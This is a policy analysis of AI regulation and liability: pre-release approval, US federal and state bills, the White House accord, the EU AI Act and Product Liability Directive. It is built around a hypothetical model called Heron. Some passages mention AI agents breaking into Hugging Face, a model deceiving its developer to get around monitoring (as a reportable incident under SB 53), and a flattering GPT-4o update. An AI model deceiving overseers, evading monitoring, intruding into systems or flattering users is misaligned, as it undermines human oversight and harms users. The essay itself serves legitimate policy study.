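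The word "imminent" matters more, because the October draft makes imminence a condition for stopping the release at all. In June, Anthropic wanted imminence to let the government act faster, for example through a temporary ban that would lapse if a court did not uphold it. Suppose experts think Heron adds a 2 per cent chance, spread over five years, of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the draft's figure, but a judge could reasonably decide that no disaster was imminent.

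The draft therefore does not fit the comparison with aircraft, because the FAA can withhold approval of a new aeroplane without first convincing a judge that the plane is about to crash.

Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. The administration had restricted Anthropic's models without going to court, and the company was already fighting the Defense Department over a separate decision to label it a supply chain risk. But lawmakers could involve a judge without making the government prove that a model is dangerous. A law could keep a model off the market until its developer met a published standard, and let the developer appeal to a judge if officials applied that standard unfairly. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions and stay much closer to what Amodei proposed in June.

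### Other bills before Congress

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down a dangerous system after an incident. The developer would not have to prove anything before release, and the system would keep running until officials stepped in. This power is useful even in a country that also requires licenses, as shown by the 737 MAX, which regulators certified and later grounded. But it does not settle whether the system should have been released.

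The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsors, would put oversight in a civilian framework and license private organisations to verify developers' work. Like Anthropic's draft, it uses the idea of imminent danger, and it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending" (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). That could be read more broadly than "about to happen", so courts might have to decide how near a disaster must be to qualify.

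Other lawmakers would go further. Semafor reports that Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency, certification of new models, and criminal penalties for companies. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Of these proposals, certification is closest to the aircraft model. A pause would be stricter, because even a developer with strong evidence of safety would have to wait.

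### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz, the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities, set up internal teams, work with independent outside auditors and form an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

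In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories of the AI accord and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim" for its board committee to meet and review whether the company has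 kept to the accord.

These commitments could help before a model reaches the public. For example, better monitoring might have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But none of the reported commitments requires a company to wait for the auditor's findings before releasing a model. The company also hires the auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that critics of self-regulation warn about. If an auditor found that Heron's developer had poor monitoring, the developer could still legally release Heron the day after the auditor reported it.

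The accord may still matter in court. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the US law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but developers of the most capable models must already assess and report risks.

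If the Commission is concerned about Heron, it can demand documents from the developer. If the documents are not enough, it can require access to the model and either test it or appoint independent experts to do so. It may then hold talks with the developer and, if the developer offers safety commitments, make them legally binding.

Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A restriction or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", with no minimum number of deaths and no requirement that the harm be imminent. CSIS notes that the EU also takes a broader view of catastrophic risk than US bills do, including violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure. The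 Commission could therefore act against some harms that fall below the thresholds in Anthropic's draft.

The burden is divided much as it is for chemicals under REACH. The developer must supply evidence, and the Commission must justify a restriction. The EU's courts can review its decision. If the developer refuses to provide information or access, or ignores a measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

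The Commission's procedure gives a developer more protection than Anthropic had in June, but it may be slower. The model can stay on sale while officials gather documents, run tests and negotiate. That delay is tolerable for a chatbot that the company can switch off, but less so for an open-weight model, because a recall order could not retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

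## Reporting duties and liability

A law can make developers produce evidence of safety without making them wait for permission to release a model. It can require them to publish what they tested, or let people harmed by a model sue the developer and demand its records. In 2024 California's legislature tried to do some of both in one bill, SB 1047, and repeatedly changed how much a developer would have to show.

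### One California bill, three standards of proof

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required the developer of a very large model to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it would make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer therefore had to assess the model's marginal risk.

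A developer that made a positive determination had to report it to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, and was exempt from many of the draft bill's other duties. A developer that could not make one could still train and release the model if it followed a written safety protocol, added safeguards and left no unreasonable risk of a disaster. A developer could not rely on a positive determination if it had overlooked a danger that the maker of a comparable model had already identified.

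In April, legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, according to the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 5 June they changed the test itself, and the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) now required a developer that wanted the exemption to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. Under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The February draft had already used "reasonable assurance" as the standard for safety protocols, so the change applied the same standard to both.

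The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed removing the exemption, which left every developer of a covered model with the full set of duties. In August Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

Heron, the hypothetical model whose weapons trial was inconclusive, would have fared differently under each wording.

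| Wording | What the developer would have to show | Heron's likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive safety determination (February) | It can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Fails, because the trial allows for a rise of 25 percentage points |
| Reasonable assurance (June) | It has good grounds, short of certainty, to think the model lacks one | Probably fails without more evidence |
| Reasonable care (August) | It tested and protected the model as a sensible developer would | May well pass, if the trial was sound and the filters are good |

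The first two wordings are about the model, while "reasonable care" is about the developer's conduct, so a careful developer can meet that standard and still release a dangerous model. Calvin defended the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. He wrote that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. "Reasonable care" is also the usual standard in negligence lawsuits, so judges know how to apply it.

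Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* acknowledges that "reasonable care" is better established in law, but argues that "reasonable assurance" probably demanded more and that legislators may have dropped it partly because of a misunderstanding. Researchers at Caltech had objected that developers could not be as confident as the bill required, although the bill already stated that it did not require certainty.

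### What the final bill would have required

As passed by both houses, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept one firm prohibition, which barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a disaster. The same rule applied to internal use, except for training and reasonable evaluation, so it would have covered much of the internal deployment that release rules miss.

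Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause a disaster and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. From 2026 it would have needed a yearly independent audit. But it did not have to send the attorney general its statement of compliance until 30 days after release. If the attorney general disagreed with the developer's judgement, the state would have had to sue and, as in most civil cases, prove its claim. The developer therefore had to produce the evidence, but it could release the model without the state's prior approval.

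Under the bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's safety protocol with those of developers of similar models. This is fair to a company that follows good practice but less reassuring if the whole industry is careless, though the bill did say that the comparison was not conclusive.

The August amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its tests without causing either would have paid no civil penalty, although a court could still have ordered it to comply. Penalties for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and those for later violations 30 per cent. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums were $100 million and $300 million.

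### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

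The objection about size is reasonable, but it does not explain why Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. That law uses the same threshold of computing power and reserves its main duties for large companies, so it is no better at covering small, dangerous models. It differs from the earlier bill mostly in what it requires for large models.

Besides the reports on risk assessments, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The law does not set the thresholds, require an audit or ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. But according to the text in AGORA, the developer must comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the developer includes it. If Heron's developer wrote in its framework that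 it would not release a model after an inconclusive weapons trial, it would break the law by releasing one after such a trial.

The developer could avoid this by writing a vaguer framework or changing the one it has. It must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. SB 53 therefore makes weakening a promise more embarrassing for the developer but adds few other consequences.

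Developers must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or inform a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late changes to the bill narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. Legislators also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is about 1 per cent of the penalty that the developer with the $1 billion model could have faced for a first offence under SB 1047.

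### New York, Illinois and the audit laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a prohibition California had given up. It also required a yearly audit. Hochul had signed on condition that legislators would amend the act, and on 27 March 2026 she approved a version that dropped both provisions, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amendment repeals the original article and replaces it with one close to SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

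The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is tougher than California's SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report most critical incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and repeat offenders can be fined up to $3 million. According to Cooley, a new office in the state's financial regulator can also write further rules, including new reporting requirements. But SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, while the amended act removed that protection from the original version.

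New York still has one ban on release. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer cannot deploy a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement includes information such as the company's owners and contact details. The ban applies regardless of how safe the model is, so a developer that has filed and paid may release a dangerous one.

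Illinois revived the audit requirement in SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The rest of the act draws heavily on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Some duties begin in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties start a year later.

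A compliance audit is useful because it can show whether a company did what it said, but it does not show whether the company promised enough. If Heron's developer promised one trial with 80 volunteers and ran it properly, an auditor could give the developer a clean report even though the trial was inconclusive.

California has since tried to improve the supply of assessors. On 9 September 2026 Newsom approved SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and includes requirements on their expertise (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Illinois therefore requires an audit and California sets standards for auditors, but neither state requires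 developers to wait for the auditor's conclusion before releasing a system.

### The report that Europe expects before release

The European Union requires more before release, though it does not require a licence either. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

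The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it has met them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept. The chapter names four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer then tests the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and compares the results with its limits, allowing a margin for error. The developer promises to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.

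The developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report by the time it places the model on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must also state what would invalidate that reasoning, such as a new way of getting dangerous answers from the model. The developer may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report first.

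The code requires something close to a safety case. SB 53 would let Heron's developer publish an inconclusive result without drawing a conclusion, but the code would require the developer to explain why a possible rise of 25 points is acceptable. If it had no good explanation, it would have to keep its promise not to release Heron. However, the developer sets its own limits and does not have to wait for the AI Office to read the report.

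### Proving a defect in an American court

These laws mostly serve regulators and the public. A person who has been harmed usually has to sue.

In most US product liability cases, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. They must show that each is more likely than not, which is much easier than proving it beyond reasonable doubt. This is still difficult when the product is a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot Heron tells a man to stop taking his heart medicine, and he has a heart attack a week later. His lawyers must show that the advice came from a defect, that he followed it, and that he probably would not have had the heart attack if he had kept taking the medicine.

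In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's supreme court held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that did not have to prove its product safe before release might therefore have to prove something similar to a jury afterwards. Since January 2026, California has also barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

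Two lawsuits have tested how far these rules apply to chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage, and let Garcia pursue product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This mattered because US courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. But in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

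The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California court that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o to release it before a competing Google product. They also say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use, and that it had not caused his death. *Raine v. OpenAI* had not gone to trial by the start of 2026.

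If those allegations are accurate, they show how liability can extend to decisions made before release. A jury could consider whether a week of testing was enough, even though no regulator had to approve the testing at the time. The claimant's burden is heavy even with complete records of the conversations, because records of what the chatbot wrote can't establish what a troubled teenager would have done without it.

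A settlement compensates one family and may frighten other companies, but the next family must prove everything again, and the public may never see the evidence.

### How the EU eases the claimant's task

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It states that software, including AI, is a product, a point that remains uncertain in American law. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. The directive also helps claimants in several ways.

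If the man with the heart attack presents enough evidence, such as his conversation with Heron and his medical records, to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that Heron was defective. It also presumes this if Heron failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

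Once the man proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proving his case excessively difficult after disclosure, he need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive therefore shifts the burden of proof in stages, and only after somebody has been hurt. It also makes reporting duties more useful, because a developer's risk report to the AI Office could become evidence in court, and a developer that kept poor records would find it harder to rebut a presumption. American reports can help claimants too. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that the RAISE Act adds to a developer's other legal duties and does not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies.

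### Faults that nobody could have discovered

Under the directive, a developer can escape liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is directly relevant to the claim that some faults appear only in use. Courts consider the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew. Member states may keep or adopt exceptions that remove the defence in some cases.

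If the GPT-4o update that flattered users had caused an injury covered by the directive, the defence would probably not have protected OpenAI, because researchers already had tests for flattery. The defence also should not easily cover a rare fault that a large automated test would have revealed, since expense is a weak excuse for skipping a test that is technically possible.

A fault of a known kind that nobody can find in advance is a harder case. Courts faced such faults in other products under the EU's earlier directive, which had a similar defence. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court held that the defence did not apply to a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a tiny crack, since manufacturers knew that such cracks occurred even if they could not detect every one. In 2001 an English court reasoned in much the same way about blood infected with hepatitis C, although no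 test for the virus had existed when some of the patients received the blood.

Developers often argue that laboratory tests always miss some dangerous answers. If courts treat chatbots like glass bottles, this argument could hurt a developer's case, because a company that makes it publicly has admitted that it knows of the risk. The company could reply that it knew only that something might go wrong, which is vaguer than knowing that glass can crack. For a new kind of fault, the defence that the company did not know of the risk may succeed, and the first people harmed would then bear the loss.

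The directive makes this defence less generous for services. It takes account of the time a product remains under the maker's control, so a company that learns of a fault in a chatbot it runs on its own computers cannot rely indefinitely on not having known about it at launch. A developer that has published a model's weights may have less control and so a stronger defence. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

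A product that developers can test fully only in use is not exempt from liability. To avoid liability, its maker has to prove that the fault was undiscoverable. This gives the maker a reason to search thoroughly for faults before release and keep good records.

### Harm that a court cannot repair

Liability works best when an identifiable person suffers a recognisable injury and the company can pay for it, but many of the harms people fear from AI don't meet these conditions.

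Some harms can't be traced to individual cases. Suppose 100,000 people use an AI system called Heron for companionship. A thousand of them would have become depressed anyway, and Heron causes 500 more cases. Without further evidence, the chance that Heron caused any one of the 1,500 cases is one in three. No one could then show that Heron was more likely than not the cause of their depression, so the developer might pay nothing for the 500 additional cases. Conversation records may help identify the stronger claims, but the developer may have no record of someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

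The EU directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover other losses, such as those of a junior writer who cannot find work or a person who becomes lonelier but not ill.

Liability may also be hard to establish when a criminal misuses a model. If a novice used Heron to make a weapon, investigators might never learn of Heron's role. Even if they did, the developer could argue that the criminal's decision, not its product, caused any deaths.

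Some harms are too large for anyone to pay for, and even full payment would not compensate people who were killed. Suppose Heron has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $400 million. If the developer would earn $1 billion from the release, it has a financial reason to go ahead, even though society would lose.
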